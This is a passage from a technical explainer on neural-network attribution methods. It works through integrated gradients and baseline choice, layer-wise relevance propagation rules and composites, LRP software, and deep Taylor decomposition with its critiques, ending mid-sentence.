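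In practice, the user averages the gradients at a finite number of points. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The paper advises users to add up the scores, compare the sum with f(x) − f(x′), and use more points if the two don't match.

For the saturated function at x = 2 and a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 · 0.5 = 1, which is the correct total. Cui and Fan point out that using only the slope at the baseline gives the first-order Taylor term, here 2, while using only the slope at the input gives gradient × input, here 0.

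The method removes the remainder but still requires choosing a baseline. The neuron with a bias is inactive along the first third of the path from the origin to (2, 1). The average derivative is therefore 2/3, and the scores are 1.33 and 0.67, the same as for the root on that line. A baseline of (1, 0) gives scores of 1 and 1, the same as for the nearest root.

Samek and colleagues prove that integrated gradients is the same as gradient × input when a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is zero. The gradient is then constant along the path, so averaging it along the path cannot remove its noise. In their experiments, they therefore average the scores over several randomly drawn paths.

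The straight line is also a choice. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, x1 is the smaller input all along the line, so it gets the whole output of 1. If we raise x1 to its full value first and then x2, x2 gets all of it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable inputs with equal values. Averaging the scores from both orders also treats such inputs equally, but it gives x1 and x2 half each in this example, and the paper calls preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

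### Baselines and the questions they answer

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) show in *Carefully choose the baseline* how much an explanation depends on the baseline the input is compared with. They used 80 climate simulations that differ only in their natural variability. Their network takes a map of one year's temperatures from one simulation and estimates that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all 80 simulations. For one 2022 map, it predicted 15.4 °C. They explained this prediction with integrated gradients, using four baselines.

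| Baseline | Output for baseline (°C) | Difference to explain (°C) | Question | Main contributing regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 | 15.4 | Why is the Earth not at 0 °C? | Tropics and middle latitudes, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 | 1.3 | Why is 2022 warmer than the 19th century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 | −0.3 | Why is 2022 cooler than 2025? | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
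| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 | −2.6 | Why is 2022 cooler than the end of the century? | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

The Himalayas are among the most important regions when the baseline is the 19th century but not when it is zero. With the 2025 baseline, the maps show hardly any relevance in the eastern tropical Pacific, even though that year had a strong El Niño. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore El Niño as natural variability. Deep SHAP, a method based on a game-theoretic rule for sharing credit, gave almost identical maps with the same baselines. Researchers who compare two methods with different baselines may therefore mistake a difference caused by the baselines for a disagreement between the methods.

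Mamalakis and colleagues note that gradient × input and standard LRP implicitly use zero as the baseline, so an input variable whose value is zero cannot receive any relevance. In the example network, x3 is zero and therefore gets none. If the baseline is instead (3, 1, 1), for which the output is 11, x3 gets a score of −4 and accounts for the entire difference in output. The contribution w_i·x_i in a linear model also uses a baseline of zero. The general form is w_i·(x_i − x′_i), where x′_i is the baseline value. With the average input as the baseline, it shows which unusual values mattered.

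Researchers disagree about what makes a good baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends one with an output near zero and no signal, such as a black image. Cui and Fan object that the first condition works mainly for classifiers with a softmax. An object detector also outputs box coordinates, and it produces boxes and class scores even for a black image. They advise choosing the baseline from the input alone and stating that the scores explain f(x) − f(x′). This advice is sound, but they also want to judge attribution methods by how closely the scores add up to that difference. That test is too weak, because the scores 5 and −3 for the neuron with a bias would pass it perfectly.

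With a black baseline, black pixels in a photograph get no relevance, even if they belong to a black cat that the network has recognised. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compares baselines on 500 photographs, using a measure that is higher when adding a map's top-ranked pixels raises the class score quickly and removing them lowers it quickly. Ordinary integrated gradients scored 0.16 with a black baseline, 0.27 with the average colour and 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph. Such tests also need a baseline, however, because they have to fill the removed pixels with something. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) proves that for a linear model, gradient × input is optimal in a removal test that fills with zeros, but other methods are optimal when it fills with random noise.

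Another option is to average the scores over many baselines drawn from the data. According to the review of earlier work in *FRInGe* (2026), this makes the result more stable and less dependent on any one baseline. The scores then describe how the input differs from a typical example. Using a single average input as the baseline instead can work poorly, because that input may be unlike anything in the model's training data. For weather models, Higgs and colleagues suggest using the usual conditions for that day of the year, a reference forecast or another simulation as the baseline, depending on the purpose.

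Mamalakis and colleagues think that classifiers need only one, uninformative baseline, because the classes already define the comparison. Work on medical images suggests that a more informative baseline can help. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains why a network finds a tumour in a microscope slide, which it processes as small patches converted into lists of numbers. A list of zeros may have an unintended meaning in such a network, and an average over the dataset leans towards the more common class. Using patches from tumour-free slides as the baseline produced clearer maps.

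*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) considers the ideal case of this idea, a "perfect counterfactual baseline". This is an input with a neutral prediction that differs from the original only in the features responsible for the prediction, much like the picture without the building. The paper proves that integrated gradients then gives all the relevance to those features, which follows directly because any feature that equals its baseline value gets a score of zero. But producing the counterfactual image requires already knowing which features are responsible, or having another model guess them.

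## Running layer-wise relevance propagation and choosing its rules

LRP works with a single input and the network's activations for that input, so the user doesn't have to supply a root point, as in Taylor decomposition, or a baseline, as in integrated gradients. In Bach and colleagues' procedure, the user instead chooses how each neuron divides the relevance that reaches it from the output. Montavon and colleagues compare the flow of relevance to an electrical circuit, in which the current that flows into a junction must also flow out.

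### The algorithm

A forward pass computes the activation a_j of every neuron, which is its value after the ReLU. The user picks one output, sets its relevance to its own value and sets the relevance of all other outputs to zero. Each neuron k then divides its relevance R_k among the neurons j that feed into it. The division depends on the contributions

z_jk = a_j · w_jk

where w_jk is the weight of the connection from j to k. The sum inside neuron k is z_k, which consists of all these contributions plus the bias. The simplest propagation rule, the 0 rule, divides relevance in proportion to the contributions:

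R_j←k = (z_jk / z_k) · R_k

A neuron usually feeds into several others, so its own relevance is the total of the shares it receives from them:

R_j = Σ_k R_j←k

The same two formulas then apply one layer further down.

In the example network, the output of 7 is the sum of h1 = 2 and h2 = 5, so these two neurons receive relevance of 2 and 5. The sum inside h1 consists of 3 from x1, −1 from x2 and 0 from x3. Since the relevance of h1 equals this sum, h1 passes these amounts back to the inputs. In the same way, h2 passes 3 to x1 and 2 to x2. The final scores are 3 + 3 = 6 for x1, −1 + 2 = 1 for x2 and 0 for x3.

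These are the scores of gradient × input, and the two methods agree for every ReLU network without biases. We can write each neuron's relevance as its activation times a factor, R_k = a_k·c_k. For an active neuron, a_k equals z_k, so the two cancel in the 0 rule and leave c_j = Σ_k w_jk·c_k, summed over the active neurons. Backpropagation computes derivatives with the same formula, so the factors at the inputs are the gradient, and LRP multiplies them by the input values.

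Biases disturb conservation. The neuron g = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) from the last section outputs 2 for the input (2, 1). Under the 0 rule, the inputs receive 2 and 1, which add up to 3 instead of 2 because the bias receives −1. Bach and colleagues suggest spreading the bias's share over the inputs if necessary, and an equal split would give 1.5 and 0.5. Leaving the bias out of the denominator instead would give 1.33 and 0.67.

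Bach and colleagues define LRP by requiring that relevance be conserved at each neuron, and they point out that many ways of dividing it meet this requirement. One of their examples divides relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. For h1, this would give 1.5 to x1 and 0.5 to x2, so x2 would appear to raise h1 when it actually lowers it. They reject this division as unrealistic for most problems because every input's relevance would have the same sign as the output.

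The scores of the intermediate neurons are also useful. Montavon and colleagues note that a user can keep only the relevance that flows through a chosen neuron, to separate parts of an explanation that a single map would mix. In the example network, the relevance through h1 is (3, −1, 0) and through h2 is (3, 2, 0), so the final score of 1 for x2 combines a negative contribution through h1 with a larger positive one through h2.

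### Five rules and their results

The 0 rule becomes unstable when large contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9.9 and has a relevance of 0.1, equal to their sum. It then passes relevances of 10 and −9.9 back to its inputs, although it accounts for only 0.1 of the output. In a deep network, many such neurons can fill a relevance map with large scores of opposite sign. The other common rules all limit this effect in different ways.

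The table applies five rules to the lower layer of the example network, after the 0 rule has assigned a relevance of 2 to h1 and 5 to h2. A superscript plus keeps only positive contributions, and a superscript minus keeps only negative ones. The formulas apply to non-negative inputs, and Σ sums the contributions to one neuron.

| Rule | Share of R_k that goes to j | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
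| 0 | z_jk / z_k | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Epsilon, ε = 0.5 | z_jk / (z_k + ε) | 5.13 | 1.02 | 0 | 6.15 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | (z_jk + γ·z_jk⁺) / Σ(z_jk + γ·z_jk⁺) | 5.4 | 1.6 | 0 | 7 |
| Z-plus | z_jk⁺ / Σz_jk⁺ | 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | α·z_jk⁺ / Σz_jk⁺ − β·z_jk⁻ / Σz_jk⁻ | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 |

The epsilon rule adds a small constant, ε, to the sum in the denominator, or subtracts it if the sum is negative. In this example, the constant absorbs 0.85 units of relevance. It absorbs a fifth of h1's relevance but only an eleventh of h2's, because the sum inside h1 is smaller. Neurons with weak or contradictory inputs therefore lose the largest share of their relevance, which makes the map sparser. For the neuron with contributions of 10 and −9.9, an ε of 0.5 reduces the scores to 1.67 and −1.65. If ε is very large, hardly any relevance reaches the inputs.

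The gamma rule favours positive contributions by increasing the positive weights. With γ = 1 it doubles them, so the contributions to h1 become 6 and −1 instead of 3 and −1. The relevance of 2 then splits into 2.4 and −0.4, so x2 still gets a negative share from h1, but a smaller one. All of the output still reaches the inputs. A larger γ shrinks the negative share further, and at γ = 10 the input scores are 5.06 and 1.94.

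The z-plus rule is the limit of this process and ignores negative contributions. It gives all of h1's relevance to x1, which hides that x2 lowers h1, but the scores cannot be negative or exceed the output. The neuron with nearly cancelling inputs passes relevance of 0.1 and 0 to its inputs.

The alpha-beta rule normalizes positive and negative contributions separately, then combines them with weights α and β, where α − β = 1. (Bach and colleagues write the rule with a plus sign and α + β = 1, so their β has the opposite sign.) With α = 1 and β = 0, it is the z-plus rule. With α = 2 and β = 1, h1 gives 4 to x1 and −2 to x2, and these add up to its relevance of 2. But h2 has no negative contributions to balance the doubled positive ones, so it passes on 10 instead of 5. If we had also used this rule for the output neuron, the total would have doubled to 24. This is less likely in large networks,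 where neurons usually have inputs of both signs, but the sum is still worth checking.

The leave-one-out effects are 5, 1 and 0. The z-plus rule matches the effect of x1 and the 0 rule matches the effect of x2, but no rule in the table matches both.

### Four steps per layer

The 0, epsilon, gamma and z-plus rules all fit into one short program. Montavon's *Tutorial* (2016) on implementing LRP, last updated in 2019, divides the work at each layer into four steps:

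1. Forward: z_k = ε + Σ_j a_j·ρ(w_jk)
2. Divide: s_k = R_k / z_k
3. Backward: c_j = Σ_k ρ(w_jk)·s_k
4. Multiply: R_j = a_j·c_j

The function ρ leaves the weights unchanged for the 0 and epsilon rules, adds γ times their positive part for the gamma rule, and sets negative weights to zero for the z-plus rule. The sum in the forward step includes any biases the layer has. The alpha-beta rule needs two runs, one for the positive contributions and one for the negative.

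For the gamma rule with γ = 1, the modified weights in the example network are (2, −1, 8) for h1 and (2, 4, 0) for h2. The forward step gives sums of 5 and 10. Dividing the relevances 2 and 5 by these sums gives 0.4 and 0.5. In the backward step, x1 gets 2·0.4 + 2·0.5 = 1.8, x2 gets −0.4 + 4·0.5 = 1.6, and x3 gets 8·0.4 = 3.2. Multiplying by the input values 3, 1 and 0 gives the scores 5.4, 1.6 and 0.

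The factors 1.8, 1.6 and 3.2 replace the gradient (2, 1, 4), so in this sense LRP is gradient × input with an altered gradient. This also makes LRP easy to program. Standard software can already run a layer forwards and backwards, so programmers only have to copy the layer and change the copy's weights.

A complete LRP explanation takes an ordinary forward pass, a second one with modified weights and a backward pass. Samek, Arras and colleagues report in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a graphics processor can compute hundreds of LRP explanations per second. By contrast, integrated gradients needs a gradient for each point on its path, and computing leave-one-out effects takes a forward pass for every pixel. LRP is faster than both, but it needs a suitable rule for each type of layer.

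### Explaining a maximum

Montavon and colleagues use the function max(x1, x2) to show what a rule such as z-plus can gain over gradient × input. For inputs that are not negative, they build it from three ReLU neurons:

max(x1, x2) = 0.5·max(0, x1 − x2) + 0.5·max(0, x2 − x1) + 0.5·max(0, x1 + x2)

Gradient × input assigns the entire output to the larger input because the derivative for the smaller one is zero. The z-plus rule instead redistributes the output neuron by neuron. When x1 is larger, the first neuron contributes 0.5·(x1 − x2) to the output, and the rule assigns all of it to x1. The second neuron is off. The third contributes 0.5·(x1 + x2), which the rule divides in proportion to the two inputs. In total, x1 gets x1 − 0.5·x2 and x2 gets 0.5·x2.

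| Input | Output | Gradient × input | Z-plus rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.10, 1) | 1.10 | (1.10, 0) | (0.60, 0.50) |
| (1.01, 1) | 1.01 | (1.01, 0) | (0.51, 0.50) |
| (1, 1.01) | 1.01 | (0, 1.01) | (0.50, 0.51) |
| (1, 1.10) | 1.10 | (0, 1.10) | (0.50, 0.60) |

The inputs barely change between the second and third rows, but gradient × input reassigns the whole output from x1 to x2, while the z-plus scores change by 0.01 each. Montavon and colleagues measure continuity by dividing the total change in the scores by the distance between the inputs and looking for the largest value of this ratio. For these two rows, the ratio is about 143 with gradient × input and 1.4 with the z-plus rule. The gradient × input ratio grows without limit as the inputs approach each other.

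They found similar behavior in a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. As they moved a "2" from left to right across the image, they added up the relevance in each quarter of the image. The network's output changed little, but the scores from sensitivity analysis and gradient × input fluctuated strongly. The LRP scores, computed with z-plus in the hidden layers, changed fairly smoothly.

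The drawback of this smoothness is that, at (2, 1), z-plus gives x1 a score of 1.5 and x2 a score of 0.5, although removing x2 would leave the output at 2. The scores also depend on how the network computes the maximum. For nonnegative inputs, max(0, x2) + max(0, x1 − x2) also gives the maximum, but the z-plus scores for this network at (2, 1) are 1 and 1. At (1, 1) they are 0 and 1, even though the inputs are equal and interchangeable in the function. Gradient × input gives the same scores for both networks wherever the gradient exists.

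### Different rules at different depths

Early users of LRP applied one rule to the whole network. Most now use a composite, which assigns different rules to different layers. In image networks, the choice of rule depends mainly on whether a layer is convolutional or fully connected. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so each neuron receives input from only a patch. In a fully connected layer, which usually comes near the output, each neuron receives input from the entire previous layer.

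Samek and colleagues recommend the 0 rule only for simple functions, such as the top layers of a network. The rule treats positive and negative contributions alike and stays close to what the network computes, but shattered gradients make its results noisy across many layers. The epsilon rule suits fully connected layers and the highest convolutional ones, where it removes weak and contradictory contributions. In lower layers, where the positive and negative effects of individual pixels are hard to separate, they prefer the gamma or alpha-beta rule, which tends to assign relevance to a group of pixels together.

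Montavon's tutorial applies this scheme to VGG-16, a widely used image classifier with 13 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers. It uses the 0 rule in the fully connected layers, the epsilon rule in the upper six convolutional layers, the gamma rule with γ = 0.25 in the next six and a pixel rule in the lowest. The tutorial sets ε in each layer to a quarter of the typical size of that layer's sums, because the effect of a fixed ε would vary between layers. In a photograph of a castle, the resulting map marks the castle's outline as evidence for "castle" and marks a traffic sign and a nearby roof as evidence against it.

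Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, measured whether composites improve on a single rule. Their composite uses the epsilon or 0 rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. In some versions, the lowest layer uses the flat rule, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. They tested VGG-16 on 50,000 photographs from ImageNet, and a shallower network, CaffeNet, on about 10,000 from PASCAL VOC. Both collections have boxes drawn around the objects.

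Each map's score was the fraction of its positive relevance that fell inside the object's box, divided by the fraction of the image that the box covered. A map that gives every pixel the same positive relevance would score 1.

| Rules | CaffeNet, PASCAL VOC | VGG-16, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Composite with α = 2 and flat rule | 2.72 | 1.90 |
| Composite with α = 1 and flat rule | 2.60 | 1.70 |
| 0 rule in all layers | 2.13 | 1.35 |
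| Alpha-beta with α = 2 in all layers | 1.84 | 1.70 |
| Z-plus in all layers | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Same score for every pixel | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best single rule differs between the two networks. The 0 rule does better than z-plus on CaffeNet and worse on VGG-16, and Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this difference to the greater depth of VGG-16. On PASCAL VOC, where a picture often contains objects of several classes, the alpha-beta rules tend to mark all the objects, whichever class the user asks about.

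For example, in a photograph of a dog and a cat, a single rule in all layers gave maps for "Bernese mountain dog" and "tiger cat" that marked much the same areas, while the composites separated the two animals. VGG-16 was trained only on pictures with one label each, so it had no direct training in distinguishing two animals in the same picture.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues conclude that composites clearly and consistently outperform the alternatives. This holds for CaffeNet, but the evidence is weaker for VGG-16, where the composite with α = 1 performs about as well as the alpha-beta rule applied in all layers. Without the correction for box size, that single rule places 70.6% of positive relevance on the object. Only one of the four composites tested does better, with 71.4%, and the others reach about 69%.

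The measure also assumes that the networks recognise objects from the pixels of the object itself. Kohlbrenner and colleagues checked this by covering either the object or its surroundings with the average colour. Covering the object lowered the class score much more, so the assumption generally holds. A network can still rely on the background in a particular photograph, and a map that correctly highlighted that background would then score poorly.

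Composites are not always the best choice outside ordinary image classification. To explain a network that answers questions about pictures of coloured shapes, Samek and colleagues used the z-plus rule for the image-processing part, because it had done better than a composite in earlier quantitative tests. The epsilon rule worked well for a network that classifies texts. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), a study of networks in geoscience, includes both Kohlbrenner's composite and a version with the flat rule in the lowest layers.

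For an unfamiliar ReLU network, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with z-plus in every hidden layer, because it has no parameter to set. Montavon and colleagues give similar advice and suggest switching to α = 2 and β = 1 if the map is too diffuse or the user needs to see negative evidence. They report that these values worked well on CaffeNet, while z-plus was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. If neither rule is satisfactory, they suggest trying others and using pixel-flipping to choose among them. This test removes the most relevant pixels and measures how fast the output falls.

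This advice is reasonable, but it leaves the user a lot of freedom. In the example network, the score of x2 ranges from 1 to 2 depending on the rule, for the same model and input. Someone who tries several rules and keeps the map that looks most sensible may just be confirming their own expectations. A published map should therefore include the rule and parameters used for each layer.

### Pixels, pooling and normalisation

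The gamma and z-plus rules assume that a layer's inputs are not negative. This is true of neurons that follow a ReLU but often not of pixels, since engineers usually shift pixel values so that their average is about zero. The box rule, also written z^B, handles this by using the lowest possible value l_i and the highest possible value h_i of each pixel. It replaces the contribution x_i·w_ij with

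(x_i − l_i)·w_ij⁺ + (x_i − h_i)·w_ij⁻

This quantity is never negative. It measures how much more the pixel contributes to the neuron's input than the smallest contribution it could make, which occurs at the lowest possible pixel value if the weight is positive and at the highest if the weight is negative.

Suppose the inputs of the example network must lie between 0 and 4. The input x2 lowers h1, but x2 is 1 when it could have been 4, so h1 is 3 higher than it might have been. The rule credits x2 with this difference of 3. It also credits x1 with 3, because x1 is 3 when it could have been 0, so the two inputs share the relevance of h1 equally. The next table compares this result with those of two rules that ignore the input values. The w² rule, which applies to inputs that can take any real value, divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights. The flat rule divides relevance equally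 among the connected inputs.

| Rule for the input layer | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box, with values from 0 to 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| w² | 1.11 | 4.11 | 1.78 |
| Flat | 3.17 | 3.17 | 0.67 |

Each rule's scores add up to 7, apart from rounding, but what they mean depends on the rule. With the box rule, dark pixels can count as evidence. In the tutorial's digit images, black has the value −1 and white +1. In the map for a "3", two bars of black background beside the digit have positive relevance, because white strokes there would turn it into an "8". The w² and flat rules give relevance even to an input whose value is zero, such as x3. Applied to an image, the flat rule shows which patch mattered but not which pixels within it. Kohlbrenner and colleagues used it in several of the lowest layers to make maps coarser, and in all convolutional layers to get only a rough location.

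Pooling layers summarise small groups of neurons, and max-pooling passes on only the largest value in each group. Bach and colleagues therefore give all the relevance to the neuron with that value. But if two neurons are almost equal, a slight change in the input can move all the relevance from one to the other, as in the max(x1, x2) example. The relevance can instead be divided in proportion to the activations. If a group has the values 4, 3.9, 0.1 and 0 and a relevance of 8, the neurons get 4, 3.9, 0.1 and 0 instead of 8, 0, 0 and 0. Montavon's tutorial treats max-pooling as average pooling in the backward pass, which has a similar effect. The result is smoother, but it gives relevance to neurons whose values the network discarded.

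Batch normalisation is a layer that rescales the sums inside neurons to make training easier. It subtracts a mean μ from each sum, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale g and adds a learned shift b. After training, all four numbers are constants, so the layer is linear and can be merged into the layer before it:

new weight = g·w / σ

new bias = g·(old bias − μ) / σ + b

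The merged network gives the same outputs as the original network. If the normalisation comes after the ReLU, it has to be merged into the next layer instead. Samek and colleagues recommend merging the layers after training and before running LRP. LRP is then applied only to convolutional, fully connected, ReLU and pooling layers.

Merging matters because a normalisation layer often receives negative values. Suppose two inputs contribute 2 and −3 to a neuron, and the normalisation subtracts a mean of −3 from their sum of −1, giving 2. If LRP treats the normalisation as a separate layer, its only input is −1. The z-plus rule passes relevance only to positive contributions, so propagation stops there. In the merged layer, the rule applies to the two original inputs and gives relevance to the one that contributed 2.

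Some networks also multiply the values of two neurons. In a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes sequences such as sentences, a gate with a value between 0 and 1 controls how much of a signal passes through. Samek and colleagues favour giving all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. The gate still has an influence, because a nearly closed gate makes the product small, which reduces the relevance passed back to it. In comparisons on standard LSTMs, giving all the relevance to the signal worked better than dividing it equally or in proportion to the two values. Attention layers, the central component of language models, also contain products and need their own rules.

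People who train their own network can make it easier to explain. Montavon and colleagues advise using few fully connected layers, because LRP tends to spread relevance over too many neurons there. They also recommend average or sum pooling instead of max pooling, and zero or negative biases. If the relevance maps are noisy, they suggest shifting the image by a few pixels in several directions, explaining each copy, shifting the maps back and averaging them.

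### Software

*Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) describes Zennit as the most flexible current library for LRP. Zennit works with PyTorch, a standard framework for neural networks, and offers ready-made composites. Its "canonizers" restructure a model before propagation, for example by merging batch normalisation. The example command in Zennit's *Getting started* guide explains VGG-16 with a composite called epsilon_gamma_box. The name lists its rules from the output to the input: epsilon for fully connected layers, gamma for convolutional layers and box for pixels. Zennit's *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* tutorial also covers a network with skip connections.

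The libraries Captum and iNNvestigate also include LRP, but their rules are harder to customise. LXT extends LRP to transformers, the architecture of most language models, and needs a modified copy of each model it supports.

Lee and Millan Arias developed DynamicLRP to avoid such adaptations. It assigns rules to basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of to whole layers. PyTorch already records these operations to compute gradients, but it doesn't store every value that LRP needs. For instance, it doesn't need to store the numbers in a sum, because the gradient doesn't depend on them. When a value is missing, DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues through the recorded operations until it can reconstruct the value, and then divides. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the 31,465 recorded operations in 15 architectures. In a test that removes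 pixels in order of relevance, it scored 1.77 on a VGG network, compared with 1.69 for a specialised implementation.

Users still have to choose rules even when coverage is automatic. Lee and Millan Arias propose dividing relevance between two added values in proportion to their absolute sizes, a kind of division that Bach and colleagues rejected. If the values are 3 and −1, the −1 gets a quarter of the relevance with a positive sign, even though it lowered the sum. A user who needs to see evidence against a prediction should check which rule the software applies at each addition.

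## Whether Taylor expansions justify the propagation rules

Bach and colleagues designed their propagation rules to conserve relevance, but many rules do that, so conservation alone doesn't justify choosing one over another. Montavon and colleagues introduced deep Taylor decomposition in 2015 to justify the choice. It applies a Taylor decomposition to each neuron separately and passes the scores down through the network. Each choice of root point yields a propagation rule.

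Montavon and colleagues want a method to be consistent, meaning that its scores add up to the output and none of them are negative. Ruling out negative scores assumes that nothing in the input counts against the prediction. Many methods are consistent, so the justification for a particular propagation rule has to come mostly from the choice of root points.

### Deriving the z-plus rule

The derivation starts at the output, which in the example network is f = h1 + h2 = 2 + 5. The output is zero wherever h1 + h2 = 0, but ReLU neurons cannot have negative values, so the only valid root is h1 = h2 = 0. Both derivatives are 1, so the Taylor decomposition around this root assigns 2 to h1 and 5 to h2.

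The next step expands the relevance of each hidden neuron as a function of the inputs. The relevance of h1 equals its activation, max(0, x1 − x2 + 4·x3), which has infinitely many roots. For inputs that cannot be negative, Montavon and colleagues look for a root by shrinking every input with a positive weight towards zero and leaving the others unchanged. Suppose we multiply the shrinking inputs by 1 − t, where t rises from 0 to 1. The sum inside neuron k then falls from z_k to z_k − t·Σ_j z_jk⁺, and it reaches zero at

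t = z_k / Σ_j z_jk⁺

At that point, an input j with a positive weight has moved by t·a_j. Multiplying this distance by the weight w_jk gives its score, and since R_k = z_k for an active neuron, the result is the z-plus rule:

R_j←k = (z_jk⁺ / Σ_j z_jk⁺) · R_k

For h1, the search runs from (3, 1, 0) towards (0, 1, 0) and finds the root (1, 1, 0). Only x1 has changed, so it gets all of h1's relevance.

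The search succeeds only if t is at most 1, so the positive contributions must be at least as large as the sum z_k. A positive bias can violate this condition. *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, a shorter account of the method, therefore limits the rule to ReLU neurons with positive inputs and a negative bias. Large image networks have positive biases, so when Montavon and colleagues explained CaffeNet and GoogleNet, they treated each positive bias as an extra neuron that receives part of the relevance. That part never reaches the pixels.

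### Other roots, other rules

Searching in a different direction leads to a different root and a different rule. The table shows the roots that five rules use for the two hidden neurons of the example network.

| Rule | How the search moves the inputs | Root for h1 | Root for h2 | Final scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Shrinks all inputs at the same rate | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 6, 1, 0 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | Shrinks inputs with positive weights twice as fast | (0.6, 0.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 5.4, 1.6, 0 |
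| Z-plus | Shrinks only inputs with positive weights | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 5, 2, 0 |
| Box, values from 0 to 4 | Moves each input towards the limit that lowers the neuron | (2, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 4, 3, 0 |
| w² | Takes the shortest way to a root | (2.89, 1.11, −0.44) | (2, −1, 0) | 1.11, 4.11, 1.78 |

The scores match those from the formulas in the last section. Montavon and colleagues choose among the z-plus, box and w² rules according to the values a layer's inputs can take. The w² rule uses the nearest root, which may be an impossible input if those values have limits. It is impossible here, where the inputs are concrete ingredients, because x3 would have to be −0.44.

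The earlier example of a neuron with a bias, max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), used two of these choices. The root on the line to the origin gives the z-plus scores, and the nearest root gives the w² scores.

Some common rules do not correspond to a root. Expanding a single neuron around a root always gives scores that add up to that neuron's relevance. The alpha-beta rule with α = 2 and β = 1 passes on 10 from h2, whose relevance is 5, so no root can produce its scores. The epsilon rule corresponds to stopping the search for a root early. With ε = 0.5, it expands h1 around (0.6, 0.2, 0), where h1 is still 0.4, and the rule absorbs this remaining relevance.

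### Networks with several layers

For a network with one hidden layer, like the example network, the derivation is exact. In a deeper network, the relevance of a hidden neuron also depends on the layers above it. A neuron that detects a vertical edge may be relevant in a picture of a fence and irrelevant in a picture of a cat, even if its inputs are the same. In the 2017 version of their paper, Montavon and colleagues first assume they can write a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs alone, and then propose models of relevance for which this is possible.

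Their main model needs no training. Suppose that the z-plus rule has already explained the layer above, whose neurons have the index l. The relevance of neuron k is then its activation times a factor c_k:

R_k = a_k · c_k, with c_k = Σ_l w_kl⁺ · R_l / Σ_m a_m·w_ml⁺

where m runs over all the neurons in the same layer as k. The factor is positive, and Montavon and colleagues argue that it depends mainly on the relevance in higher layers and only weakly on the inputs of neuron k. They therefore treat it as a constant. (A pooling layer adds another factor, the ratio of the pooled value to the sum of the group, which stays the same if all the values in the group double.) Multiplying a neuron by a positive constant does not move its roots, and it scales all the shares equally. The derivation for a single neuron then applies unchanged, and the user can repeat it layer by layer down to the input.

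In this form, the argument requires the z-plus rule in every layer except the lowest, which may use the w² or box rule. The original derivation therefore does not cover the composites that did best in the tests of Kohlbrenner and colleagues. Montavon and colleagues later argued that other single-neuron rules also carry over to deep networks.

The factor can change with the activations. Suppose the output neuron computes max(0, a1 + a2 − a3) from the activations 3, 1 and 2. Its output is 2, and the z-plus rule gives 1.5 of this to the first hidden neuron, so the factor is 1.5/3 = 0.5. The decomposition uses this value down to a1 = 0. But if a1 falls to 2 while the other two activations stay the same, the factor drops to 0.33, and at a1 = 1 it is zero because the output neuron switches off. Even for small changes from a1 = 3, the first hidden neuron's relevance falls by 0.875 per unit of a1,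 rather than the 0.5 that the decomposition uses. The approximation is better when negative contributions are small, and without a3 the factor would always be 1.

Montavon and colleagues also tried a model that does not assume a constant factor. They trained a small network to predict the relevance of each neuron in an upper layer from the activations below it, with a negative bias that depends on the relevance further up, and then decomposed the prediction. They tested both models on digit detection with a network that had two nonlinear layers. The maps looked similar in quality. The trained model's scores added up to nearly the whole output, and the constant-factor model's scores added up to all of it. This is some evidence that the constant factor did little harm, but the network was shallow and the maps were compared by eye. Training a relevance model for each neuron would take too long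 in large networks, so Montavon and colleagues used only the constant-factor version there.

### The objections of Sixt and Landgraf

Sixt and Landgraf examined the general procedure behind these rules, which computes each layer's relevance from a Taylor expansion of the relevance in the layer above. They proved several results about ReLU networks that undermine the reasons for using this procedure.

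Even when the network is split into neurons to make good roots easier to find, each root must lie in the input's linear region. None of the propagation rules includes a check for this. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the region available for a root in a given layer is never larger than the linear region of the network above that layer. A neuron's relevance is a function that contains all the layers above, so its formula changes wherever a neuron in those layers switches on or off. In the example with three activations, the output neuron switches off at a1 = 1, so a root at a1 = 0 is outside the region, although it is a good root of the first hidden neuron considered alone.

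Another result concerns roots that stay where they are when the input changes slightly. The relevance that a neuron passes to an activation a_j is a derivative multiplied by the distance a_j − ã_j, where ã_j is the value at the root. The layer below needs to know how this product changes with a_j. Inside a linear region the derivative is constant, and if the root is fixed, the distance grows by exactly 1 for each unit of a_j. Differentiating the relevance therefore returns the derivative that went into it. Repeating this step in every layer gives the ordinary chain rule, and the scores at the input are

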